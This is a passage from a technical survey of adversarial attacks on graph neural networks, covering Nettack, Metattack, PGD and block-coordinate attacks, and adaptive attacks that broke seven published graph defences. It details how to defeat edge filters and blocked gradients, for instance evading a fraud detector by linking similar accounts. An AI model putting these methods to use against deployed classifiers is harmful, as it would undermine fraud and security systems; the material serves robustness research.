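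A node with three neighbours has d = 4. Its own features have a weight of 0.25, and those of a neighbour with d = 9 have a weight of about 0.17. If an attacker adds a fourth neighbour, these weights fall to 0.20 and about 0.15. The new edge therefore adds the new neighbour's features and reduces the weight of the existing ones. In a two-layer GCN, the effect reaches nodes two steps away.

### Evasion, poisoning and the size of the target

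A poisoning attack changes the graph before training, while an evasion attack changes it afterwards and leaves the model's weights fixed, as in the image attacks described so far. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) considered evasion unrealistic for node classification, because the model normally trains on the same graph that contains the nodes it classifies, and so has to be retrained if that graph changes. But evasion attacks are easier to compute, and they test the worst case for a particular trained model.

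An attacker tries to change the prediction for one node in a local attack, or to cause as many errors as possible across the graph in a global attack. In both cases, the budget Δ limits the number of edge flips, each of which adds a missing edge or removes an existing one. Global budgets are usually a percentage of the graph's edges, and local budgets often depend on the target node's degree, which is its number of edges.

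### What breaks the image recipe

PGD on images takes small steps, over which the gradient predicts the change in the loss fairly well. On a graph, the gradient estimates the effect of adding a small fraction of an edge, but the attacker has to add the whole edge. Zügner and colleagues compared the gradient with the actual change in the loss for individual edge flips. The two often differed, sometimes even on whether a flip would help the attacker.

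Trying every combination of flips isn't feasible either. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, so there are about 7.8 trillion ways to choose just two to flip, and a budget of 5% of its edges allows 399 flips.

Nodes also affect one another's predictions, whereas changing one image doesn't affect a fixed network's prediction for another. An attacker can therefore change a node's prediction without altering the node or its edges. Zügner and colleagues call this an influencer attack and give the example of a fraudster who hijacks several accounts to change how a model classifies another one.

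Each image has its own budget of ε, but all the targets of a global graph attack share one budget, so the attacker has to decide which nodes are worth attacking as well as how to attack them.

### Nettack and Metattack

Nettack, the local attack from Zügner and colleagues, avoids the unreliable gradient by calculating the exact effect of each flip on a simpler model. It works as follows:

1. Remove the ReLU from a two-layer GCN, which leaves scores of Â²XW, and train this surrogate model.
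2. For every allowed flip, calculate the target's new margin under the surrogate. A short formula updates the relevant entries of Â² without recomputing the whole matrix.
3. Make the flip that lowers the margin most, then repeat until the budget runs out.

Nettack can also change a node's binary features, such as which words a paper contains. It rejects edge flips that would noticeably alter the graph's degree distribution, because limiting the number of flips doesn't by itself guarantee a realistic graph.

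Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack with a budget of the target's degree plus two, and retrained the GCN on each altered graph. On their Cora graph, Nettack reduced the share of targets classified correctly from 90% to 1%. The share was 3% with a version of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and 61% with random edges to nodes of other classes. When Nettack could manipulate only five of the target's neighbours, 67% of targets were still classified correctly. The FGSM attack did much worse on a graph of political blogs, where 41% of targets were still classified correctly, compared with 6% for Nettack.

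The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020) notes that Nettack takes too long on large graphs, but *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) still includes it among the attacks compared.

*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduced the first global poisoning attack on node classification, now known as Metattack. It treats the adjacency matrix as a hyperparameter. For each flip, the attack trains a surrogate model from scratch for 100 steps, then backpropagates through the whole training run to estimate how each edge affects the loss after training. It reverses the sign of this "meta-gradient" for existing edges and makes the flip with the highest resulting score. The attacker doesn't know the test nodes' labels, so the strongest version uses a trained model's predictions.

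Flipping 5% of the edges raised the error rate of a retrained GCN from 16.6% to 24.5% on Cora-ML and from 6.4% to 22.5% on the political blogs. An attack that ignored how the edges affect training raised the Cora-ML error rate to only 17.2%. On Citeseer, another citation graph, the poisoned GCN did worse than a classifier that ignored the edges.

Metattack lowers accuracy almost entirely through its effect on training. Zügner and Günnemann poisoned Cora-ML with a larger budget of 25%, then trained a GCN on each version of the graph and tested it on the other. The GCN trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the poisoned one. The GCN trained on the poisoned graph was only 52% accurate on the clean one. The 83% is poor evidence that the first GCN would resist an evasion attack, because Metattack hadn't optimised its flips for fixed weights.

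### PGD on flip probabilities

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, made gradient steps possible by relaxing the problem. They gave each pair of nodes a number s between 0 and 1, which they interpreted as the probability of flipping that pair. During the search, the GCN runs on a graph with fractional edges:

edge value = a + (1 − 2a) · s

where a is the original entry, 0 or 1. If s = 0.3, a missing edge gets a value of 0.3 and an existing one a value of 0.7. The evasion attack then goes like this:

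1. Run the GCN on the fractional graph and compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to every s. The loss is either the negative cross-entropy or a Carlini-Wagner margin loss, added up over the nodes.
2. Take a step to reduce this loss: s_new = s − η · gradient, where η is the step size.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set, in which every s is between 0 and 1 and all of them together add up to at most Δ.
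4. After the last iteration, use the probabilities to draw actual flips.

The attack uses the gradient's magnitude as well as its sign, as L2 attacks on images do. The edge flips share one budget, so the magnitudes are needed to pick out the ones that matter most.

Clipping each value separately, as for pixels, may not be enough here, because the s values must also add up to no more than the budget Δ. The projection first clips every s to the range from 0 to 1. If the total is then within the budget, it stops. Otherwise, it subtracts the same amount μ from every original s and clips the results to the same range, choosing μ so that they add up to exactly Δ.

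Suppose a step leaves three possible flips at (0.9, 0.7, 0.4) and the budget is one flip. The total is 2.0, so the projection has to remove 1.0. Subtracting μ = 1/3 from each gives about (0.57, 0.37, 0.07), which adds up to 1.

Clipping generally makes μ harder to find. Subtracting 1/3 from each value in (0.9, 0.7, 0.1) would make the last one negative, and clipping it to zero would give a total of 0.93, leaving part of the budget unused. The correct μ is 0.3, which gives (0.6, 0.4, 0). With millions of pairs, nobody knows in advance which values will reach zero, so Xu and colleagues find μ by bisection. They start with a range that must contain μ, try the midpoint, and keep the upper half if the total is too high or the lower half if it is too low. For (0.9, 0.7, 0.4), the range starts at −0.6 to 0.9, and the first three midpoints are 0.15, 0.525 and 0.3375, the last of which is close to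 the correct value of 1/3.

### From fractions to whole edges

A graph with 0.57 of an edge isn't a valid adversarial example, so the attack has to turn the probabilities into whole flips. Xu and colleagues draw 20 random samples, flipping each node pair with its own probability s. They discard the samples that exceed the budget and keep the most damaging one that remains.

The projection keeps the expected number of flips within the budget, but individual samples can exceed it. For (0.57, 0.37, 0.07), about 50% of samples contain exactly one flip, 26% contain none, and 24% exceed the budget with two or three. Samples without a flip are valid but leave the graph unchanged. The chance that all 20 samples exceed the budget is negligible, though the best valid one may be much weaker than the fractional solution.

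Two edges that reinforce each other show how this can happen. Suppose a node's margin is

m = 0.3 − 0.2·(s₁ + s₂) − 0.8·s₁·s₂

and the budget is one flip. At s₁ = s₂ = 0.5, the margin is 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the fractional attack succeeds. With either edge flipped completely and the other left alone, the margin is 0.1 and the prediction is correct. Flipping both would cause an error but costs two flips. The fractional attack has therefore found an error that no valid graph can reproduce.

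In this example the node is robust to one flip, but in a larger graph, 20 random samples may miss a valid attack. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, replaced the first random sample with the Δ pairs that have the highest probabilities. This guarantees at least one candidate within the budget and made the attack stronger, but it may introduce bias. They also recommend monitoring the gap between the fractional and whole-edge results. A large gap may mean that the search found a good attack but the rounding lost it, in which case the surviving predictions are weak evidence of robustness.

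### What Xu and colleagues measured

Xu and colleagues tested a GCN with fixed weights on the citation graphs Cora and Citeseer, with a budget of 5% of the edges. They ran PGD for 200 iterations. The table gives the share of misclassified test nodes.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Metattack | 22.7% | 31.2% |
| Greedy gradient attack | 25.2% | 34.6% |
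| PGD, cross-entropy | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD, Carlini-Wagner loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

DICE randomly removes edges within classes and adds edges between them. It hardly affected the GCN, so a model that withstands DICE may still have little robustness. The greedy attack, a variant of Metattack without the retraining, is the fairest comparison with PGD because both target fixed weights. The error rate under PGD was 1.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher than under the greedy attack, depending on the graph and the loss.

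For models that retrain, Xu and colleagues alternated between updating the weights to limit the damage and updating the flips to increase it. This "min-max" attack raised the error on Cora to 30.8%, compared with 29.6% for Metattack. On Citeseer, Metattack was slightly ahead, with 39.7% against 39.6% for the better version of min-max. Xu and colleagues cautioned that the comparison isn't quite fair, because poor weights from their retraining may have added to the error.

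They also used PGD for adversarial training. On Cora, training against a 5% budget of edge flips cut the error under a 5% attack from 28.0% to 22.0%, and the error on the unaltered graph stayed at about 18%. Under a 10% attack, twice the training budget, the model did little better than an ordinary GCN, with an error of 32.1% compared with 32.7%.

### Where cross-entropy spends a shared budget

When an attacker targets one image or one node, raising the cross-entropy loss usually moves it closer to being misclassified. A global attack normally raises the average cross-entropy over many nodes. This average can grow without any new errors, so a rising loss doesn't prove that the attack is working. In some experiments with small budgets, Geisler and colleagues saw accuracy fall in the first iterations and then recover almost to its original level while the loss kept rising.

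The reason is that cross-entropy has no upper limit. Its gradient is largest for nodes the model already gets badly wrong, so the attack uses flips to make them even more wrong. The Carlini-Wagner loss avoids this because it stops rewarding the attack once a node is misclassified, but it rewards lowering any positive margin equally, even one far too large to overcome.

Suppose there are two classes, and one flip would change the probability of a node's true class as shown below. The last three columns give the resulting rise in each loss, where a higher loss is better for the attacker.

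| Node | Probability of true class | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already wrong | 0.10 to 0.01 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.024 |
| Barely correct | 0.55 to 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.396 |
| Confidently correct | 0.99 to 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.65 | 0.005 |

Only the flip on the barely correct node causes a new error. An attack using cross-entropy would choose the node that is already wrong, and an attack using the Carlini-Wagner loss would choose the confidently correct one.

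Geisler and colleagues set two conditions for a global attack's loss:

- A node that is already misclassified should contribute no gradient.
- Among correctly classified nodes, those closer to the decision boundary should have a larger gradient.

They proved that a greedy attack with such a loss causes the most errors possible under two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the attacked nodes do not influence one another. The second is that the number of edge flips needed to misclassify a node depends only on its margin and grows with it. Real graphs satisfy these assumptions only roughly, and they come closest when the budget is small compared with the graph.

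The masked cross-entropy loss meets the conditions, at least with two classes. It averages cross-entropy over only the nodes that are still classified correctly. This loss greatly strengthened greedy attacks but hardly helped PGD, because of the projection. Once a node is misclassified, its gradient disappears and no longer raises the probabilities of the edge flips responsible, but the projection still subtracts μ from them at every step. Those probabilities shrink until the node is classified correctly again, and the node can then go back and forth across the decision boundary for the rest of the run.

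For PGD, Geisler and colleagues therefore relaxed the first condition. The loss should still reward pushing a misclassified node a little further past the boundary, but this reward should level off. The tanh margin does this:

tanh( highest logit of any other class − logit of y )

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is steepest at zero and flattens as its output approaches −1 or 1, so the gradient is largest for nodes near the boundary on either side and close to zero for nodes far from it.

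The next table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML after each attack flipped 10% of the edges. Without an attack, accuracy was 82.7%.

| Loss | Greedy attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Replacing cross-entropy with the best alternative loss for each attack raised the greedy attack's damage from 9.1 to 18.6 points and PGD's from 10.7 to 16.5. PGD had done more damage than the greedy attack with cross-entropy, as Xu and colleagues had found, but with these losses the greedy attack was about two points ahead. PGD's earlier advantage may therefore have depended partly on the loss.

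The tanh margin isn't always the best choice. When Geisler and colleagues transferred the PGD attacks from the GCN to their own defence, Soft Median, edge flips chosen with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 74.5%, compared with 75.8% for the tanh margin. Losses that put more weight on confident nodes also became competitive at large budgets, where the attacker can flip enough edges to target harder nodes.

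### Random blocks for large graphs

PGD as Xu and colleagues designed it stores a value for every possible edge, and the number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of nodes. A stored list of the existing edges is much smaller, as Geisler and colleagues calculated for several graphs:

| Graph | Nodes | All possible edges | Existing edges only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 31.58 MB | 0.32 MB |
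| PubMed, citations | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB |
| Larger citation graph | 169,343 | 114.71 GB | 23.32 MB |
| Products, items for sale | 2,449,029 | 23.99 TB | 2.47 GB |
| Papers100M, citations | 111,059,956 | 49.34 PB | 32.31 GB |

An attack needs several times as much memory as the matrix itself, so attacking PubMed takes about 20 GB. For Papers100M, Geisler and colleagues estimated that earlier methods would need about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes.

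Their remedy, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), uses the fact that only a small fraction of pairs can be flipped anyway. At any time it stores the flip probabilities of a random block of pairs and treats all the others as zero:

1. Draw a random block of b pairs and set their flip probabilities to almost zero.
2. Take a gradient step on these b values and project them so that they add up to at most Δ.
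3. Keep the pairs whose probabilities are still above zero, and replace the rest with new random pairs. If more than half the block is above zero, also replace the lowest ones, so that half of the block is new.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of iterations.
5. Stop replacing pairs and continue with smaller steps to refine the probabilities.
6. Go back to the iteration with the highest loss and draw whole flips as before.

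Apart from the memory the model itself needs, PR-BCD's memory use grows with the block size b instead of the square of the number of nodes. On the graph with 169,343 nodes, a global attack with a block of 10 million pairs used 4.29 GB, compared with about 1 TB for ordinary PGD. PR-BCD was no weaker than PGD on Cora-ML, where a 10% budget reduced the GCN's accuracy to 64.5% with PR-BCD and 66.2% with PGD.

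The largest global attack was on Products, with almost 2.5 million nodes. Flipping roughly 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, about what a network that ignores the edges achieves. In 500 iterations with 10 million node pairs each, PR-BCD can examine at most 5 billion, or less than 0.2%, of the graph's roughly 3 trillion possible edges. The attack presumably works because many edges do similar damage, so a random sample contains enough damaging ones.

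A block that is too small can still make a model look more robust than it is. Geisler and colleagues found that block size hardly mattered on small graphs but had a stronger effect on larger ones, where more iterations could make up for a small block. Anyone evaluating a model on a large graph therefore needs to check that a larger block or a longer run doesn't cause many more errors, just as anyone using PGD on images needs to check the number of steps.

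### Local attacks on 111 million nodes

On the largest graphs, the model itself is hard to run, because a GCN with several layers needs the neighbours of a node's neighbours, and so on, which can soon include much of the graph. For Papers100M, Geisler and colleagues instead attacked PPRGo, a model designed for large graphs. PPRGo computes a single weighted sum for each node. The weights come from personalised PageRank, which measures how often a random walker who keeps returning to the node visits each of the others. PPRGo keeps only the largest weights.

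Flipping an edge changes these weights, so the attack also needs their gradient. Geisler and colleagues used a formula that updates one node's weights directly when its incoming edges change. With this formula, a local attack used under 3 GB of memory and took about 15 seconds per iteration. It changed around 90% of the predictions with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, even though 30 iterations with blocks of 2,500 candidates cover less than 0.1% of the nodes that an attacker could link to the target.

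PR-BCD also runs directly on the model under test, whereas Nettack chooses its edge flips on a linear surrogate. On Cora-ML, PR-BCD was slightly stronger than Nettack at every budget. It beat SGA, a more scalable attack that also uses a linear surrogate, by a wider margin. With a budget of half the target's degree, PR-BCD succeeded on 65% of targets on a GCN and SGA on 51%. When Geisler and colleagues retrained the GCN on the altered graphs, the success rates were 79% for PR-BCD and 64% for SGA, so flips chosen for fixed weights also worked well as a poisoning attack here.

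### The greedy variant

Greedy randomized block coordinate descent (GR-BCD) uses the same random blocks but does not use flip probabilities. At each iteration, it draws a block, computes the gradient for every pair in it, and immediately flips the pairs with the largest gradients. It spreads the budget evenly over the iterations, so with a budget of 1,000 flips and 500 iterations, it would make two flips per iteration.

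GR-BCD has no step size to tune and no fractional solution to round. Its block can also be smaller than the total budget, which saves more memory. But it rarely reverses a flip, so a poor early choice normally stays in the graph, whereas PR-BCD can lower the probability of a flip as soon as better flips appear.

The better attack depends on the model. With 10% of the edges flipped on Cora-ML, an ordinary GCN had 61.9% accuracy under GR-BCD and 63.5% under PR-BCD. A GCN that first uses PageRank to spread each node's links over a wider neighbourhood had 70.3% under GR-BCD and 64.5% under PR-BCD. An evaluator who ran only GR-BCD, the greedy attack, would have overestimated the second model's accuracy under attack by at least 5.8 points.

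The attacks on both of those models used the models' own gradients. For most defences, Geisler and colleagues computed the global attacks on an ordinary GCN and transferred them, partly because many defences weren't differentiable. They tested Soft Median both ways, and its accuracy was 75.2% under the transferred PR-BCD attack and 69.0% under the direct one.

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (Guerranti, Yi and colleagues, 2023) used PGD and the block attacks to re-examine models that learn by comparing altered copies of a graph. Earlier tests of their robustness had typically relied on random noise or transferred attacks, but this paper attacked the models directly, flipping 5% of the edges. On a dataset of proteins, where each model assigns a class to a whole graph, the accuracy of an ordinary GCN fell from 74.0% to 68.0%, while that of AD-GCL, one of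 the contrastive models, fell from 73.7% to 26.3%. On another dataset, DD, AD-GCL was more accurate under attack than the GCN, at 29.2% compared with 8.6%.

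## Adaptive attacks on graph defences, 2022

By 2022 researchers had spent five years breaking image defences with attacks designed for each one, but hardly anyone had done the same for graphs. Geisler and colleagues had attacked their own Soft Median defence directly, and said that most graph defences had never been tested this way. At the 2022 NeurIPS conference, Mujkanovic and colleagues presented custom attacks on seven popular defences. Against these attacks, most of the defences were no more robust, or only marginally more robust, than an undefended graph convolutional network (GCN).

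### Seven defences out of 49

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by approach and chose one from most categories, usually the most cited one with public code.

| Approach | Defences | Chosen for attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the graph before training | 7 | Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN |
| Clean the graph during training | 4 | ProGNN |
| Adversarial training and similar | 10 | None |
| Other changes to training | 10 | GRAND |
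| Weight edges by a fixed rule | 5 | GNNGuard |
| Weight edges by a probabilistic model | 6 | RGCN |
| Combine neighbours more robustly | 4 | Soft-Median-GDC |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | None |

They chose the defences before running any experiment and reported the result for every one they assessed, so they can't have picked only those that happened to break. But they left out adversarial training, as Tramèr and his co-authors had for images, so the study isn't evidence against adversarial training for graphs.

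The seven defences work as follows:

- Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, then trains an ordinary GCN.
- SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified version that keeps only its strongest patterns.
- ProGNN learns a cleaned-up graph and the network's weights together.
- GRAND randomly sets features to zero, spreads the rest over each node's neighbourhood, and trains a network to give consistent predictions for the randomised copies.
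- GNNGuard compares linked nodes in every layer and drops the edges between dissimilar ones.
- RGCN describes each node by a probability distribution and gives less weight to features with a high variance.
- Soft-Median-GDC, the full name of Geisler and colleagues' defence, replaces the GCN's weighted average of neighbours with something close to a median.

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested every defence against both evasion and poisoning, using local and global attacks, whereas some of the original papers had considered only evasion or only poisoning. On the citation graph Cora-ML, global evasion attacks could flip 5% of the edges and global poisoning attacks 2.5%. The budget for a local attack equalled the target node's degree, so an attack on a node with four edges could make four flips. The attacks changed only edges, because only one of the seven defences was also designed to handle altered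 features.

### How far accuracy fell

All seven defences did worse under adaptive attacks than under non-adaptive ones, and some did worse than the undefended GCN. SVD-GCN was the most extreme case, with its accuracy on Cora-ML falling to 24% under global poisoning and 9% under global evasion. The non-adaptive attacks used here were already stronger than those in most defence papers, so the drop from the originally published figures is probably larger.

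In *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023), Hou, Feng and colleagues later ran similar tests on the other six. The first three columns of figures below are for global evasion with 5% of edges flipped. The usual attack runs PGD on a separate GCN and transfers the result to the defended model, while the adaptive attack runs PGD on the defended model itself. The last column gives accuracy under an adaptive local attack with a budget equal to the target node's degree.

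| Model | No attack | Usual attack | Adaptive attack | Local adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 85.0% | 76.0% | 75.3% | 2.7% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 83.7% | 77.8% | 73.9% | 4.7% |
| ProGNN | 85.6% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 4.0% |
| GRAND | 86.1% | 80.2% | 76.2% | 7.3% |
| GNNGuard | 83.1% | 79.9% | 74.6% | 14.0% |
| RGCN | 85.7% | 77.7% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Soft Median | 85.0% | 81.8% | 78.6% | 46.7% |

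All six defences beat the GCN by 1.7 to 5.8 points under the usual attack, but three fall behind it under the adaptive attack. RGCN is one of the three, though its deficit of 0.3 points is too small to be very meaningful.

The transferred attack overstates robustness more at larger budgets. With 40% of the edges flipped, GNNGuard kept 69.9% accuracy under the transferred attack, 20 points more than the GCN. Under the adaptive attack it kept 51.0%, less than three points more than the GCN. A network that ignores the edges scores 65.0% on this graph however an attacker changes them. GNNGuard therefore seems to use a heavily altered graph safely when tested only with the transferred attack, but the adaptive attack shows that its users would do better to ignore the edges.

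Soft Median is the exception because it weights each neighbour by e^(−β·distance from the median), where β sets how sharply the weight falls with distance. Suppose a node's neighbours have feature values of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and an attacker adds a neighbour with a value of 9. The plain average rises from 1 to 3. With β = 1, Soft Median gives the new neighbour almost no weight, and the result stays at about 1.0.

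A median only resists outliers while they are a minority, and the local results fit this. Soft Median's accuracy was 62.7% with a budget of half the target's degree and 46.7% with a budget equal to it. At one and a half times the degree, where added neighbours can outnumber the real ones, it collapsed to 8.0%. (These local figures are rough, with standard deviations of up to 14 points between data splits.)

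### The attack in six steps

Mujkanovic and colleagues set out their procedure so that designers could use it on their own defences:

1. Understand the defence. A filter that runs before training needs a different attack from an extra training loss or a new kind of layer.
2. Probe for obvious weaknesses. Transfer edge flips from a related model, or use an attack without gradients. For single nodes, they tried every possible flip, made the most damaging one, and repeated.
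3. Attack with gradients. Start with a single-gradient attack, which is quick to adapt, and move on to PGD once it works. For poisoning, take the gradients through the training process.
4. Repair the gradients. Replace or remove any component that blocks them or makes them unstable, but only while searching. The flips must finally face the complete defence.
5. Change the loss. In place of cross-entropy, they used margins, including the tanh margin for global attacks.
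6. Tune the settings, such as the step size, the number of steps and the optimiser.

The fourth step matters a lot for defences with a cut-off. If a filter removes every edge below some similarity, the gradient for those edges is exactly zero, so it tells the attacker nothing about them. Soft-Median-GDC uses such a filter in its preprocessing. Mujkanovic and colleagues switched these filters off during the search so that every edge had a gradient. They also switched off components that made the search harder but barely helped the defence.

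Tuning could determine whether an attack worked at all. Metattack, the greedy poisoning attack, was sometimes weaker when its surrogate model was trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update, than with plain stochastic gradient descent. Capping the size of the gradients stabilised some PGD attacks, presumably because a single very large gradient can otherwise undo the progress of earlier steps. Very small divisors were also kept from getting too close to zero.

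The adaptive attacks took a reasonable amount of work. A first working attack took about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN and three days for SVD-GCN, and the same fixes to the attack could often be reused on other defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a defence should make at least a reasonable effort to break it.

### Meta-PGD

In a poisoning attack, an edge flip matters in two ways:

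effect of a flip = effect with the weights fixed + effect through the retrained weights

Suppose an edge flip raises the attack loss by 0.3 while the weights stay fixed, but retraining on the altered graph then lowers the loss by 0.5. An evasion attack would choose this flip, even though it helps the defender once the model is retrained. Metattack accounts for both effects by computing gradients through the whole training run, but its greedy search rarely undoes an early mistake.

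Meta-PGD uses the same gradients in a search that can change its mind:

1. Give every possible flip a probability, as in PGD on a fixed GCN.
2. Train a model from scratch on the resulting graph of fractional edges, recording each update of the weights.
3. Compute the attack loss of the trained model, and backpropagate through all the recorded updates to the flip probabilities.
4. Take a gradient step and project the probabilities back into the budget.
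5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then draw whole flips from the final probabilities.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that Meta-PGD was often stronger than Metattack. Both almost always beat the simpler approach of computing an evasion attack and retraining the model on the perturbed graph. The alternating "min-max" attack from Xu and colleagues was weaker than this simpler approach. But Metattack is greedy, so a single run also gives its attack for every smaller budget. For example, its first 50 flips are its attack for a budget of 50.

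Meta-PGD can be unreliable. Random choices during training add noise to its gradients, and holding them fixed sometimes helped. It could also do better when it started from another attack's edge flips rather than an unaltered graph.

### SVD-GCN and the low-rank step

An adjacency matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength. SVD-GCN keeps only the strongest few, which gives a low-rank approximation of the graph. This defence is based on the observation that Nettack's edge flips mostly affect the weak patterns, so discarding those removes much of the attack.

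The approximation protects the model from both of the obvious attacks. Nettack uses its budget on edges that the approximation removes. PGD's gradients are unstable because the formula for how the patterns change divides by the gaps between their strengths, some of which are tiny.

Mujkanovic and colleagues separated the altered graph into the original matrix A and the attacker's changes δA. During the search, they replaced the approximation of the altered graph with

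low-rank(A) + δA · weight(A)

where each change is multiplied by its own weight. The first term doesn't depend on the attacker, so the unstable gradient disappears. The weight measures how well an edge lines up with the strong patterns, and hence how much of the change is likely to survive the approximation.

For example, one possible flip would raise the loss at a rate of 5 if it reached the GCN intact, but its weight is 0.05. Another has a rate of 2 and a weight of 0.6. Multiplying rate by weight gives gradients of 0.25 and 1.2, so the attack chooses the second flip, whereas Nettack would have favoured the first. Adding the same weights to Nettack's scoring rule fixes Nettack too.

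Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) keeps the real component in the forward pass, but this attack used the substitute in both the forward and backward passes until the final test. The substitute only had to rank the edge flips usefully, and the fall to 9% accuracy on the real SVD-GCN shows that it did.

### ProGNN and the random seed

Breaking ProGNN took more than one insight. The defence alternates between updating the network's weights and the graph's edge weights. Its loss combines cross-entropy with terms that favour a graph close to the original, with few edges, low rank and links between similar nodes.

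The first poisoning attempt used PGD to compute flips on a trained model, then retrained the model on the altered graph. It worked only if the retraining used the same random seed, which fixes the initial weights and other random choices. With a different seed, the attack failed and ProGNN looked robust. The flips had exploited the peculiarities of one set of weights, so their failure did not show that other flips would fail.

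The remedy was to train several models on the clean graph with different seeds and pick one at random for each PGD step. Flips that help against only one model then tend to lose weight when another is picked. This is similar to expectation over transformation (EOT), except that the randomness comes from training rather than from the defence's predictions.

Training several ProGNN models takes a lot of computation, mostly because of the term that rewards low rank. Mujkanovic and colleagues dropped this term for the auxiliary models, and the attack was no weaker. They also dropped it for Meta-PGD because the term isn't differentiable. Ordinary PGD sometimes got stuck at a low loss, so they added random restarts. Meta-PGD also stalled quickly, so they started it from a strong set of flips that it had already found on a GCN. Breaking ProGNN took all of these changes together. With only one of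 them, the attack would have failed and the model would have looked robust.

### Why filtering suspicious edges fails

Several of the seven defences are based on an observation about one attack, often Nettack. For example, Nettack tends to add edges between dissimilar nodes, so a designer builds a filter that removes such edges. The filter works against Nettack because Nettack isn't designed to evade it.

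Jaccard-GCN measures the similarity of two papers as the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in either. Papers with 20 and 25 distinct words, 5 of them shared, have a similarity of 5/40, or 0.125. If the filter removes edges between papers with similarity below 0.1, and eight of an attacker's ten new edges fall below that threshold, only two reach the GCN and the attack looks weak. An attacker who knows the rule can search only among pairs at or above the threshold, so all ten edges get through.

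Even if only 1% of Cora-ML's 3.9 million node pairs passed the filter, the attacker could still choose from about 39,000 candidates for the 399 flips in a 5% budget. The filter also can't restore real edges that the attacker deletes.

The same reasoning applies to defences that add a term to the training loss, since an attacker can add that term to the attack loss. *GPromptShield* (2026) still names reliance on such hand-picked properties as the main reason graph defences fail against adaptive attacks. It describes an alternative in which a detector learns from adversarial edges to recognise unusual edges in general. Although a learned detector is harder to describe than a similarity threshold, an attacker with white-box access can also include it in the attack loss, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten image detectors.

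Forcing the attacker to use less suspicious edges can still help if those edges do less damage. Hou and colleagues' defence, RUNG, gives an edge no weight once its two nodes differ by more than a set amount, so their adaptive attacks had to concentrate on edges between similar nodes. With 5% of edges flipped, RUNG kept 78.9% accuracy, about the same as Soft Median. Under local attacks with a budget of twice the target's degree, RUNG kept 69.3% and Soft Median 8.7%. Since zero weights can hide gradients, these figures would be more convincing if they came from someone else's attack. Flips transferred from other models were all weaker than the direct attack, which is somewhat reassuring because stronger transferred attacks would have been a warning sign.

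*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports that no attack changed any of GNNGuard's predictions on Chameleon, a graph whose linked nodes often belong to different classes. This robustness is undesirable because GNNGuard achieved it by removing every edge in the graph.

### What an attacker can be expected to know

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* objects that full access to a defence's code and weights is a strong and often unrealistic assumption. It instead gives the attacker the training data and labels, which they can use to train a surrogate model. It excludes attacks designed for a particular defence, arguing that in practice neither side knows the other's model or strategy.

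On that basis, GNNGuard is the best defence for graphs where linked nodes usually share a class. With one flip per target, seven attacks changed an average of 5.01% of its correct predictions by evasion and 5.92% by poisoning. On Cora, none of the seven changed more than 8.4% by evasion. But Hou and colleagues' adaptive attack reduced GNNGuard's accuracy from 82.7% to 44.0% with a budget of 20% of the target's degree, which is one flip for a node with five edges. The two tests used different target nodes and different versions of the graph, but those differences could hardly explain a gap this large.

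*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* also ran one general attack, PR-BCD, directly on defended models and found only marginal differences from the transferred version. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a standard attack doesn't repair the gradients that a defence's filter blocks. Repairing them was the step that required the most ingenuity from Mujkanovic and colleagues.

Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that transferred attacks matter for security, but they treat robustness as a property of the model that doesn't depend on what an attacker knows. A designer who has tested a defence only against transferred attacks can fairly claim that it stops those attacks, and this may be all some users need.

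But even the practical claim depends on attackers not knowing how the defence works. An attacker who guesses that a fraud detector discards links between dissimilar accounts can link similar ones instead, without seeing the detector's code.

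## Building an AutoAttack-style test for graph models, 2021 to 2026

Breaking a single graph defence can take an expert several days, so graph researchers would benefit from a fixed test like AutoAttack that anyone can run without tuning. Some parts of AutoAttack work on graphs with little change, especially when the attacker alters node features. Edge attacks need different projection, steps and scoring. No standard parameter-free ensemble of edge attacks appears to exist as of late 2026.

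### Node features

A node's features are a list of numbers, much like the pixel values of an image. If the features are continuous and each node has its own L-infinity or L2 budget, Auto-PGD (APGD) can perturb them as it perturbs pixels, with the same step-size rule, projection and momentum.

Many benchmark graphs, however, don't have continuous features. The papers in Cora-ML normally have 2,879 features recording which words occur in the abstract, and adding 0.03 to one of these has no meaning. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, replaced these features with 384 continuous values that a language model computed from each abstract.

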